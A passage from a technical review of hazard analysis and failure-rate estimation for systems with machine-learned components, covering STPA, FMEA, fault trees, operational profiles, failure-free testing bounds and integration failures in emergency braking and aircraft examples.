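In the scenario with the woman in the road, the analysis finds that glare defeats the detector but doesn't explain why. The reason may lie in the training data, which is outside the control structure of a car in use. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. According to their table, only two of these modelled development as well as operation. None of the 31 examined the internal workings of a component.

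The survey led Qi and colleagues to propose DeepSTPA, whose control structure includes data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. It treats developers as controllers whose decisions can be unsafe. It also divides the neural network into layers and treats what passes between them as further control loops.

They demonstrated the method on an emergency braking system in which, unlike in the running example, the learned component decides when to brake. It learns by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in simulation and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward, set by a rule that a developer writes. One of the unsafe control actions they listed is an incomplete reward rule, such as one that neglects a secondary goal. This entry is useful because it lets an analyst trace a wrong braking command to a decision that a particular person made and could revise.

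The entries for the inside of the network are less convincing. One is a filter window so large that the network extracts too little information from its input, and another is a gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and the true value. Neither is a command from a controller to a process, so the four kinds of unsafe control action don't fit them well. Qi's earlier HAZOP method for the underwater vehicle had the same problem at its innermost level. The remedies the analysis produces, such as varying the training data and replaying past experience, are standard practice in reinforcement learning, and a team could adopt them without a hazard analysis.

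Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with plain STPA using their own ratings on six attributes. They rated plain STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially", with low cost and complexity, and DeepSTPA as identifying them "comprehensively", with high cost and complexity. They did not report how many hazards each method found. The plain STPA came from an earlier study of a braking system with sensors, a controller and actuators, whereas the DeepSTPA analysis had a learned agent to cover. They acknowledge that a diagram with more control actions can be expected to yield more unsafe ones. The comparison therefore shows that DeepSTPA produces a larger diagram and takes longer, but not that a team using it would prevent an accident that a team using plain STPA would miss.

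Plain STPA can probably cover the training process, contrary to what Qi and colleagues suggest, because an analyst may put any controller in the diagram, including a developer. The survey shows that analysts rarely include developers, so a method that prompts them to is still worth having.

### The people in the loop

Because analysts are free to choose the controllers, they can also concentrate on people. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that hold a patient in position during a breast X-ray. It is meant for patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the position themselves. Staff cannot hold them because of the radiation.

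The team first mapped the procedure in eight stages with the help of radiographers, roboticists and people with limited mobility. They used SHARD, a relative of HAZOP with five guide words, for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA for commands and actions by the radiographer and the patient. With STPA they found 35 unsafe commands and actions, and rated 19 of them as high hazards. For example, a radiographer may trigger the X-ray before the patient's posture is stable, or a patient may move away before the arms have returned to their resting position. The team also listed seven errors that could occur at any stage, such as misreading a status light or trusting the automation too much.

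These findings changed the design. The robot was originally required to respond to a command within a second. Under the revised requirement, it must first confirm that the patient is ready and her posture is valid, and the one-second limit applies only after that. The team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. They credit STPA, alone or together with SHARD, with nine of the 19 revisions and five of the eight additions. One addition requires the display to show at each stage whether the robot or the radiographer decides when to proceed.

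Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards came from timing, premature actions and misread system states, with no component failure. The examples are plausible, but this result follows partly from how the work was split between two methods. The STPA covered only human actions, so it could not find a broken sensor, and the SHARD table contains plenty of sensor and calibration faults. The analysis also describes a planned procedure, so until patients and radiographers use the robot, nobody will know which of the 35 actions they actually take, or whether the new confirmations annoy people enough that they click through them.

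### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

The comparison by Sulaman and colleagues comes closest to the running example. They applied both STPA and FMEA to one forward collision avoidance system, which detects an obstacle with radar and a camera, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already carried out the STPA in a 2014 study with Abbas and colleagues. Armin Beer, a co-author with experience of safety-critical systems, then did the FMEA without looking at the STPA results.

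FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, for a total of 30 different hazards. The paper's summary diagram shows 13 found by both methods, nine by STPA alone and eight by FMEA alone. Its detailed table shows 11 found by STPA alone. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so there are 13 shared hazards in FMEA's list and 11 in STPA's. On either count, each method missed a substantial part of what the other found.

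Advocates of STPA say that it is better at finding hazards that involve software, people and interactions between components. Sulaman and colleagues' comparison provides only slight evidence for this. They classified 8 of the 11 hazards found only by STPA as software hazards, along with 5 of the 8 found only by FMEA. (These counts follow from the published percentages, and a hazard could belong to several classes.) Two of the STPA-only hazards involved interactions between components, and none of the FMEA-only ones did. The methods differed more clearly in the causes they identified. STPA produced a longer and more detailed list, especially of delayed or missing signals, because the analyst had to consider each command as absent, wrong or late.

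One hazard that STPA missed was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which a method built around control might be expected to find. This hazard had the highest risk priority number in the FMEA table, 80 out of a possible 125.

Neither method found any hazard that the team classified as human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but the way they drew the control structure may also explain it. They included controllers for collision assessment, braking and engine torque, but did not treat the driver as a controller. In the mammography study, where the people were the controllers, every unsafe control action was a human one.

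Earlier comparisons favoured STPA more strongly. In one cited by Sulaman and colleagues, on an unmanned cargo spacecraft for the International Space Station, STPA identified all the causes that fault tree analysis and FMEA had found, and more in software and system design. (Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it.) In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, STPA produced 19 safety requirements missing from the two official analyses. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that the previous comparisons with methods such as FMEA were carried out by people who had introduced STPA or helped to develop it. Analysts who are expert in one method and want it to succeed will probably find more with it.

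Their own study avoids that problem, but a different person applied each method, so the two lists may differ because of the analysts, Sulaman and Beer, rather than the methods. Nobody compared the lists with accidents or test failures either, so we don't know how many of the 30 hazards matter. STPA is a good way to find hazards in commands and feedback, but a team that replaces FMEA with it will probably miss some hazards that FMEA would have found, even as it finds new ones.

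### Labour, and help from language models

Sulaman and Beer roughly estimate that the two analyses took them about the same time, but they studied a small system, with one analyst for each method, and did not look for controllers outside the car. Hong and colleagues describe STPA as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and used mainly in fields such as aviation. Software developers seldom have the time or the training for it.

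They propose to let a language model do much of the writing. Their example is an assistant that recommends hiking trails, which they chose because it looks harmless. With prompts that followed the steps of STPA, OpenAI's GPT-4o listed 20 groups of people with a stake in the product, 145 losses they might suffer, and 1,159 hazards. The hazard step took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Under human supervision, the model then merged similar hazards until 50 remained.

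Some of these hazards are useful to identify. Hong and colleagues say that without a systematic analysis they would not have anticipated that a trail assistant could send people to ecologically sensitive areas or recommend a route in dangerous conditions. Other hazards add little. For example, "system does not support user customization" leads to the loss "lack of personalization", which nearly restates the hazard.

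The later steps depended more on people. Hong and colleagues chose three of the 50 hazards and picked from the 10 to 15 safeguards the model suggested for each. One was a dashboard for monitoring the assistant. When they examined the new control structure, they found nothing to ensure that anyone would look at the dashboard or keep responding after too many false alerts. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for removing false ones, and a monthly check with the operator. STPA worked as intended here, because it showed that the dashboard was itself a controller with inadequate feedback.

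The example shows that a language model can generate candidate hazards with little human effort. Hong and colleagues did not ask safety engineers to analyse the same assistant, so the example doesn't show how many important hazards the model missed, or how many of the 1,159 an expert would have rejected. Using the model also mostly shifts people's work from listing hazards to judging which ones deserve attention. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely on the model too much, and that those without safety training may produce a superficial analysis. A long, tidy list of hazards makes a superficial analysis harder to notice.

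### Judgement, completeness and probability

The results of an STPA depend heavily on the analyst, even when the analyst follows the procedure closely. In the system that Sulaman and colleagues studied, a driver who brakes after a warning sends a reset signal. They rate an unsafe reset as negligible because automatic braking would still prevent the collision. But the reset is part of how automatic braking is turned off. Unless the system restarts immediately, a driver who brakes too gently could be left without help, as in the scenario above, so another analyst might well have rated the same entry as catastrophic.

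Qi and colleagues, citing the handbook, call the four kinds of unsafe control action complete, meaning that any unsafe command will fit one of them. Analysts can still miss unsafe commands, because a controller left out of the diagram produces no entries, and no step in the procedure reveals the omission.

The overlap between two separate analyses gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If each match counts as one hazard, the STPA of the collision avoidance system identified 22 hazards, the FMEA identified 19, and 11 were in both. The estimated total is then 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, which would leave eight hazards that neither analyst found. The calculation assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find.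 Neither assumption is likely to hold, since both analysts worked from the same documents and obvious hazards turn up in every analysis. Both problems tend to make the estimate too low.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Analysts therefore don't have to invent an occurrence rating for a detector's mistakes, which was a weak point of FMEA, but they get a list of scenarios with no measure of how often each will happen. The scenario with the woman in the glare may arise once in a thousand crossings or once in a billion. Longer braking would protect her but cause more collisions from behind. To decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, engineers have to know how often each situation occurs and how often the detector fails in it.

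## How often will a learned component fail, and can that be measured?

Engineers usually set a limit on how often a part may fail before they measure how often it does. They derive this limit from a target for the whole system. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The target is a "positive risk balance", meaning that people must get hurt less often with the system on than when humans drive in the same conditions. In a worked example with simplified figures, manual driving leads to 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the system's rate must be lower than that by some safety factor.

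Werling and colleagues compare a design with the target by multiplying four numbers: how often a dangerous situation arises, how likely the system is to respond wrongly, how likely that response is to lead to a collision, and how likely the collision is to injure someone. In one of their examples, another vehicle partly blocks the lane about twice in 100 hours, and a simulation gives a 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a severe injury each time. The result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour, more than seven times the human rate, so the engineers have to change the design.

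### Dividing the target with a fault tree

A fault tree shows how the chance of a wrong response depends on many parts. It starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the possible causes, joining them with two kinds of gate. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the upper one, so its probability is roughly the sum of theirs if all are small. Under an AND gate, the lower events must all happen together, so the upper event's probability is the product of theirs if they are independent.

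For the emergency braking system, an encounter is an occasion when the car will hit a person unless it brakes. Suppose the engineers allow the car to fail to brake in one encounter in 100,000. The numbers below are invented.

| Event | What causes it | Highest allowed probability per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake | The brake controller fails OR receives no command | 10⁻⁵ |
| The brake controller fails | A defect in the controller | 10⁻⁶ |
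| The brake controller receives no command | The driver does not press the pedal AND the planner requests nothing | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The driver does not press the pedal | Distraction or surprise | 10⁻² |
| The planner requests nothing | The camera OR detector OR tracker OR planner fails | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The camera, tracker or planner fails | A defect in that part | 5 × 10⁻⁵ each |
| The detector fails | It misses the person for too long | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

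The detector is allowed to fail 750 times as often as the brake controller because the driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for a brake controller failure, since her pedal also works through the controller. The detector's higher limit therefore depends on an attentive driver. If drivers come to trust the system and fail to react in one encounter in ten, the planner's limit drops to 9 × 10⁻⁵, which the camera, tracker and planner would exceed even with a perfect detector. The multiplication is also valid only if the driver's lapses are independent of the detector's misses, but darkness makes both more likely.

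Putting a learned component into a fault tree departs from normal practice. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that safety assessments for civil aircraft assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software. For software, they set a level of rigour for the development process, which rises with the severity of the possible harm. Pai makes an exception for a neural network because its inputs occur with some frequency, and so its errors do too.

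Events in a fault tree either happen or don't, which suits a broken wire better than a detector. A detector that finds a person ten metres too late has missed its requirement, but the car may still slow down enough for the person to survive. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which each sensor first detects an obstacle, instead of a pass or a fail. They replace the fault tree with a Bayesian network, which can use these distances to estimate a collision speed.

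### The operational profile

Suppose the detector finds 99.95 percent of the pedestrians in a test set of images. Its miss rate of 0.05 percent, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, can't be compared with the budget of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, even though it is lower, because the test counts images while the budget counts encounters. In the test, a missed person on a distant pavement also counts as much as one ten metres ahead. And whoever assembled the test set chose its mixture of day and night, crowds and empty roads, which may be quite unlike what drivers meet.

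An operational profile describes that second mixture. It is a list of situations with the share of actual use that each one makes up. If the situations don't overlap and together cover every encounter, the overall failure probability is

P(failure) = Σ u(s) · f(s),

where u(s) is the share of encounters in situation s and f(s) is the probability of failure in that situation.

For example, suppose 95 percent of encounters are easy, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and 5 percent are hard, with a failure probability of 10⁻². The overall failure probability is 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 10⁻² = 5.95 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the detector's budget. If the share of hard encounters doubles to 10 percent, perhaps because winter comes or the carmaker enters a market with darker roads, the overall probability rises to 1.09 × 10⁻³, which is over budget even though the model is unchanged. On a test set made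 up half of hard cases, the same detector would fail at a rate of 5.05 × 10⁻³.

Hard encounters account for 84 percent of the failures in the first calculation, so halving the failure probability in them would reduce the total by 42 percent, while halving it in easy encounters would reduce the total by 8 percent. Training tends to improve performance more in the easy encounters, because, as the National Academies committee notes, learning methods favour common cases and make more mistakes on unusual ones.

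Measuring a profile takes substantial work. Werling and colleagues take the frequency of each situation from cars that customers already drive. Those cars have older sensors, so their data show how often a lane is partly blocked but not how well the new sensors would detect it. To measure detection, the engineers need a development fleet with the new sensors. They also re-enact rare situations on a test track, drawing the conditions at random from the distribution in the customer cars' data.

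Engineers also have to decide which conditions to treat as different situations. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data on the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle intruding into the lane. Four factors can affect that distance: the intruding vehicle's offset (the larger it is, the more of the vehicle is visible), its angle, the car's own speed and rain. In the first experiment, engineers start with every factor at its low setting and raise one at a time, which takes 100 runs with repeats. They find that the angle makes no difference. In the second, they try all 16 combinations in 96 runs and find that the angle has no effect at low speed but a large one at high speed. The first experiment missed this because it never raised angle and speed together. A profile based on it would have put some dangerous encounters in the same row as harmless ones.

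### Dividing the input space into cells

A situation such as "night, wet road" still contains easy and hard images. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) split the space of possible inputs into much smaller cells. For each cell, they estimate how often an input from it will turn up in operation and how robust the classifier is there, meaning how consistently it gives the right answer across the cell. They then combine the cells according to the operational profile to get a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level.

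The sum has the same form as before, but each test provides more information. A conventional test would count an image as a success even if the detector would miss the person in a slightly darker version. Zhao and colleagues also examine inputs close to each image, so they can count that fragility towards the failure probability. Their method doesn't depend on the classifier's internal design.

The number of cells limits the method. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures of 100 by 100 black-or-white pixels, a number with more than 3,000 digits. For camera images, engineers can estimate the profile only from a sample or a compressed description of the picture, and a kind of scene missing from the sample gets almost no weight in the sum. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated a prototype on simplified cases. Their result is also a probability per input, so for a braking system, engineers still have to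 convert it into a probability per encounter.

### From images to encounters

Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 5 percent of images, and the car brakes too late only if the detector misses her in five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the detector instead misses the same 5 percent of people in every image, the probability is 5 percent, which is 160,000 times as high. A test on separate images would not distinguish these two detectors, because both have a 5 percent miss rate.

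Real detectors are somewhere in between. The five images span half a second, during which the woman wears the same coat under the same street lamp, so whatever made the detector miss her in the first image will probably make it miss her in the next. Even a small share of such persistent misses can dominate the result. Suppose that 1 percent of people are always invisible to the detector, and that it misses everyone else in about 4 percent of images, independently each time. The overall miss rate per image is still 5 percent. The probability of missing all five images is 1 percent, almost entirely because of the people it never detects, and taking twice as many images per second would not reduce it.

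Engineers can avoid the problem by counting encounters directly. They run the detector on whole recorded sequences and count each person once, as detected in time or not. This uses up data quickly, because a four-second approach recorded at ten images per second produces 40 images but counts as only one trial.

### An aircraft example with twelve images

Pai works all the way from a safety target to a requirement on a neural network. The network is part of an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and the network looks for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew.

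The crew are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with an allowed probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allocates a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so half of that share, 2 × 10⁻⁴, is allowed for each taxi operation.

The aircraft's speed and stopping distance determine how long the system has to detect a sign. At the highest taxiing speed, about 15 metres per second, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection, and Pai works with 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

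If m is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten would thus be good enough for a system that may miss one sign in 5,000.

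Pai also calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent images to be 99.9 percent sure that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 (half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124) of the true rate. The formula holds for any distribution of inputs, so it may require more images than other methods, but the images must still be independent and representative.

Pai acknowledges that the images from one approach are not independent. He argues that this does no harm, because the formula only sets the requirements, and engineers must later verify the system on realistic sequences. This defence works only if they verify the requirement for whole approaches and not just the one for images. Suppose the network never recognises one sign in ten, perhaps because dirt has faded it, and always recognises the rest. The network then misses 10 percent of images, which the image requirement allows, so the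 test on 26,393 images would reveal no problem. But the system misses 10 percent of signs, which is 500 times the target.

The choice of six detections is also open to question. Requiring only five would let the network miss almost 18 percent of images, but the system would also confirm more signs that don't exist. Pai leaves false detections to future work and says that omitting them makes the current requirements more optimistic than they should be.

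### How much failure-free testing is enough?

A team may see no failures in n encounters even if the component can fail. If each encounter independently has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The usual convention is to reject every value of p for which this chance is below 5 percent. The largest remaining value satisfies e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np = ln 20, or about 3. After n encounters without a failure, the team can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n.

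For the detector's budget of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, this means 4,000 encounters without a failure. A limit of 10⁻⁴ requires 30,000, and Pai's target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires 15,000 failure-free approaches to a sign. Tests of this size are expensive but possible, especially with recorded sequences.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so demonstrating the limit of 10⁻⁴ would then take about 47,000 encounters. A detector that only just meets the limit will probably fail the test. If its true failure probability is 10⁻⁴, it has a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a failure. At 10⁻⁵, the chance is 74 percent. To be likely to pass, a detector therefore needs a true failure probability of about a tenth of the limit its developers hope to demonstrate.

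The bound also holds only for the conditions of the test. The encounters must follow the operational profile, so 30,000 daytime crossings provide very little evidence of how the detector performs at night. They must also be independent, so 100 recordings of each of 300 people do not count as 30,000 trials. The detector must stay the same throughout. After retraining, the team can replay its old recordings, but if the developers have used them to improve the detector, the result will be too favourable. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping the validation data away from the development team for this reason.

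They also use an estimate that differs from the 3/n bound. If a component fails k times in n trials, they estimate its failure probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is the average failure probability after updating on the data, assuming every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. With no failures in 1,000 trials, this best estimate is about 0.001, while the upper limit from the 3/n bound is 0.003. Anyone quoting either number in a safety case should specify which it is.

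Werling and colleagues use the estimate to reduce the amount of testing needed. In their example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively, which gives estimated failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that two or more fail together is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. Using the car's design in the calculation therefore reduces the testing by a factor of about 100, provided that the sensors fail independently.

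### Failure rates too low to test

Such testing becomes impractical for the most dangerous functions. Aviation uses a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for failures that could destroy an airliner. By the same reasoning as before, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that nobody can establish such rates for software by experiment. Their argument also applies to building several versions and multiplying their failure rates. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate that testers can check. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But a shared weakness that defeats both once in 100 million hours would make joint failure about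 a hundred times more frequent, and testers would need 300 million hours to rule it out. The assumption of independence is as hard to test as the claim it supports. Models that extrapolate from the failures found and fixed so far don't solve the problem, because they also need data from the range of rates in question.

This is a serious objection to the three-sensor calculation. Werling and colleagues address it partly through the system's design, which uses a camera, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) trained on separately collected data. They also model conditions that affect several parts, such as rain, which shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance. These measures make independence more plausible, but only with regard to shared causes that the engineers have thought of.

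Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that a system has run for t hours without failing, and that nothing else is known about it, so all failure rates were equally plausible before the test. After the test, the probability density at each rate r is proportional to e⁻ʳᵗ. Averaged over all rates, the chance that the system survives a further s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. To be 99 percent sure that the system will survive the next 1,000 hours, testers would first have to see it run for 99,000 hours without failing. A claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour must therefore rest mostly on other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or experience with similar products, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could be strong enough.

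Bayesians reply that engineers seldom start from complete ignorance. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90 percent sure that a system's failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and they assign the other 10 percent to a serious flaw that would cause a failure every 10,000 hours on average. A feasible test of 50,000 hours without a failure would reduce the probability of the flaw to less than 0.1 percent, raising their confidence in the 10⁻⁹ rate to more than 99.9 percent.

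But if the possible flaw causes a failure only once in a million hours, the same test reduces the probability of the flaw only from 10 to 9.6 percent. The expected failure rate is then still almost 100 times the target. Testing is good at ruling out systems that are much worse than hoped, but poor at ruling out moderately worse ones. Strigini and other researchers later developed "conservative" Bayesian methods, in which engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions that fit those beliefs. This prevents a convenient choice of prior from producing the result, but someone still has to justify the 90 percent. For ordinary software, the justification might come from reviews and a record of similar programs. It is harder to find for a learned detector, which is not written from a specification and changes with every retraining.

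These arguments concern extremely low failure rates, which many driver aids don't need. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system whose designers limit how hard it can steer, so that a driver can correct almost any mistake. An acceptable rate might then be one failure in 1,000 hours, which testers could demonstrate with about 3,000 hours on the road. The difficulty returns when the driver is allowed to look away, because the sensors and software must then meet on their own a requirement they used to share with the driver. Werling and colleagues call it an "approval trap" to build such a car first and then try to prove its safety only by driving it.

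### What the standards accept as evidence

The main guidance for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers insufficient performance, to learned components. Manufacturers have to make an assurance argument for their own project, with evidence for each safety claim. The document does not prescribe in detail what a product or process needs for an acceptably low risk, because applications differ too much and the technology changes too quickly.

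The document has clauses on several kinds of evidence that can go into such an argument, including dataset checks, testing of the component and the integrated system, virtual and physical tests, safety analysis, and field data. It treats quantitative targets and qualitative arguments together, so a measured miss rate can be one piece of evidence among others. The manufacturer also has to reassess the argument periodically while the cars are in use. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the requirements for a learned component should draw on what it has to do in the car, the definition of its input space, and insufficiencies discovered in operation.

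Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's target down into error rates for the learned component. They find no adequate method for doing this in the older standards when a car has no supervising driver. They also note that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends the same development methods whatever the required level of safety, whereas ISO 26262 demands more rigour as the possible harm grows. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) calls ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars, but concludes that the existing standards together still don't cover all the weaknesses of neural networks.

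Pai expects aviation regulators to require a quantitative safety objective for each learned component as well as a level of development rigour. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed linking such objectives to a model's performance metrics, but according to Pai the guidance doesn't explain how to derive valid requirements from them. When he wrote in 2025, a joint European and American industry committee was still working on a standard for learned components in aircraft. His calculation is a proposal for filling this gap, and no regulator has yet adopted it in the form he gives.

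### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies committee concludes that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. It proposes that developers list the scenarios a system will meet, decide how accurate the system must be in each according to the possible harm, and collect data until the system reaches those levels. It also recommends that a separate team specify and collect the data for verification.

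This would also make the result less sensitive to the operational profile. Testing the earlier detector in each situation would have revealed its failure probability of 10⁻² in hard encounters, however rare those encounters were overall. The committee wants benchmark datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state the severity of harm in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk below a set limit across a range of possible profiles. Few public datasets exist for safety-critical uses, let alone ones with this structure.

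Mathematical proof could in principle replace some testing, because it can cover every input of a certain kind at once. The committee found that the leading methods for neural networks work on small images and small networks, and are "orders of magnitude" behind the perception models in use. These methods also tend to prove that tiny changes to the pixels don't alter the output, but the changes that matter on the road, such as fog or snow, are hard to express in those terms.

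The largest gap is in moving from evaluating a component to evaluating the complete system. The committee distinguishes reliability under expected conditions, robustness under slightly abnormal ones, and resilience, the ability to keep working or recover when something unforeseen happens. Machine learning researchers have concentrated on the reliability of individual models, have recently begun to study their robustness, and have hardly studied resilience. The committee found few methods of any kind for evaluating whole applications in their real surroundings. It also concluded that general performance metrics are usually insufficient for judging safety, so even a well-measured miss rate has to be considered together with what the rest of the car does with the detector's output.

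## How do parts that pass their own tests fail together?

A car can hit someone even when every part meets its own requirement. To write a requirement for one part, engineers have to make assumptions about the others, such as how fast they respond or what their output values mean, and testing that part alone rarely checks those assumptions. Some of the resulting failures can happen without any learned component, but others are more likely with one because nobody can state exactly what it will output.

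### Delays that add up

Suppose the car with the emergency braking system is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The figures in this example are invented. The detector must find pedestrians from 25 metres away, and the detector, tracker and planner must each finish within 0.3 seconds. The brakes must slow the car by 7.5 metres per second every second. Each team tests its own part, and every part passes.

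If all three parts use their full time, the car travels 13.5 metres in the 0.9 seconds before the brakes act. Braking then takes v²/2a = 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 metres. The car therefore needs 28.5 metres to stop, but the detector only has to find the person at 25 metres. If the car first detects her at that distance, it hits her at about 26 km/h.

The engineers divided the distance incorrectly. A range of 25 metres leaves 10 metres for processing, or about 0.67 seconds, so each part should have had a limit of 0.22 seconds. Pai avoided this problem in his aircraft example by working backwards from the stopping distance to the detection range.

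A few drives in the complete car might not reveal the error. If each part usually takes 0.2 seconds, the car needs 24 metres and stops with a metre to spare. At 45 km/h, it stops within 22 metres even in the worst case. The failure requires a fast car and three slow parts. The parts may well be slow at the same moment if they share a processor, because a crowded crossing gives all of them more to do.

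### Mismatched assumptions at an interface

Two parts can also exchange a number that their developers interpret differently. Suppose the tracker measures the distance to a person from the camera, which sits two metres behind the front bumper, while the planner treats it as the distance from the bumper. The tracker passes its tests because its distances are correct, and the planner passes because its testers supply distances measured from the bumper. When the two run together, the car stops two metres closer to the person than it should.

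Learned components make such mismatches easier to create because their outputs often look alike. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) draws on experience at Google to describe how these systems become hard to maintain. One warning sign it lists is a prediction that engineers pass on as a plain number, with no information about which model produced it or how to use it. A score of 0.8 could be a probability, or it could be meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same model.

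Missing information also causes trouble. A tracker that has located a person only once cannot calculate her velocity. If it reports zero instead, the planner cannot distinguish her from someone who is standing still.

### Errors that grow on the way

A small error in one part can cause a large error in a later part. Suppose a car is approaching a person 40 metres ahead at 15 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, she is 38.5 metres away, but if the detector's second box is slightly too high in the image, the tracker might place her at 39.5 metres. The detector's testers would probably count that box as correct, since the distance is off by less than 3 percent. But if the tracker calculates speed from those two positions, it gets 5 metres per second instead of 15. The calculated time to collision is then 7.9 seconds instead of 2.6, so a planner that brakes only below four seconds doesn't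 brake. Averaging over more images would reduce the error but add delay.

When several learned components pass errors to one another, it can be hard to decide which one to repair. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses an image-captioning system with three such components, which Besmira Nushi and colleagues had studied earlier. A visual detector lists the objects in a picture, each with a confidence score. A language model turns the list into 500 candidate sentences, and a ranker chooses the one that best fits the picture. The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake".

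The captioning system mentioned a blender that wasn't there. Its detector had reported one with low confidence, and its language model had built an odd sentence around it, which the model ranked only 108th but the ranker chose. Kästner and colleagues contrast this with a program that calculates taxes. If a tax return is wrong, an engineer can check whether each module gave the right result for its input and repair the one that didn't. The captioning system has no such standard for its components, because its developers expect each one to be wrong some of the time and rely on the others to compensate.

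### Improvements that make the system worse

Repairing a component doesn't always help either. For another photograph, of a teddy bear and a keyboard, the system's caption described a teddy bear sitting on a computer. The researchers corrected the detector's list of objects by hand. They removed the computer and gave every real object full confidence. The new caption was worse, because it included a person who was not in the picture. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the correction gave more weight to the word "glasses", and that the language model scored a person wearing glasses as more plausible than a bear wearing them.

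Sculley and colleagues summarise the underlying problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model combines all its inputs, so if the typical values of one input change, the best way to use the others may change too. They also apply the principle to training settings, thresholds and data selection.

Suppose the pedestrian detector is overconfident and gives a score of 0.9 to boxes that contain a person only 70 percent of the time. The tracker's engineers have found by trial that accepting boxes above 0.85 works well. The detector's team then corrects the scores, so the same boxes now get 0.7. The detector does better on its own tests, but the tracker discards all of those boxes, including the 70 percent that contain people. Sculley and colleagues warn of this situation, in which a model has adapted to errors in its input and somebody silently corrects them. They suggest freezing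 a copy of the old signal until engineers have checked the new one, although the frozen copy becomes outdated and somebody has to maintain both versions.

Retraining the later component on the new output seems the obvious remedy, but it is not always enough. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a "self-defeating improvement" as a change that makes one model better by its own test and a later model worse, even after engineers have retrained the later one. They identify several ways this can happen:

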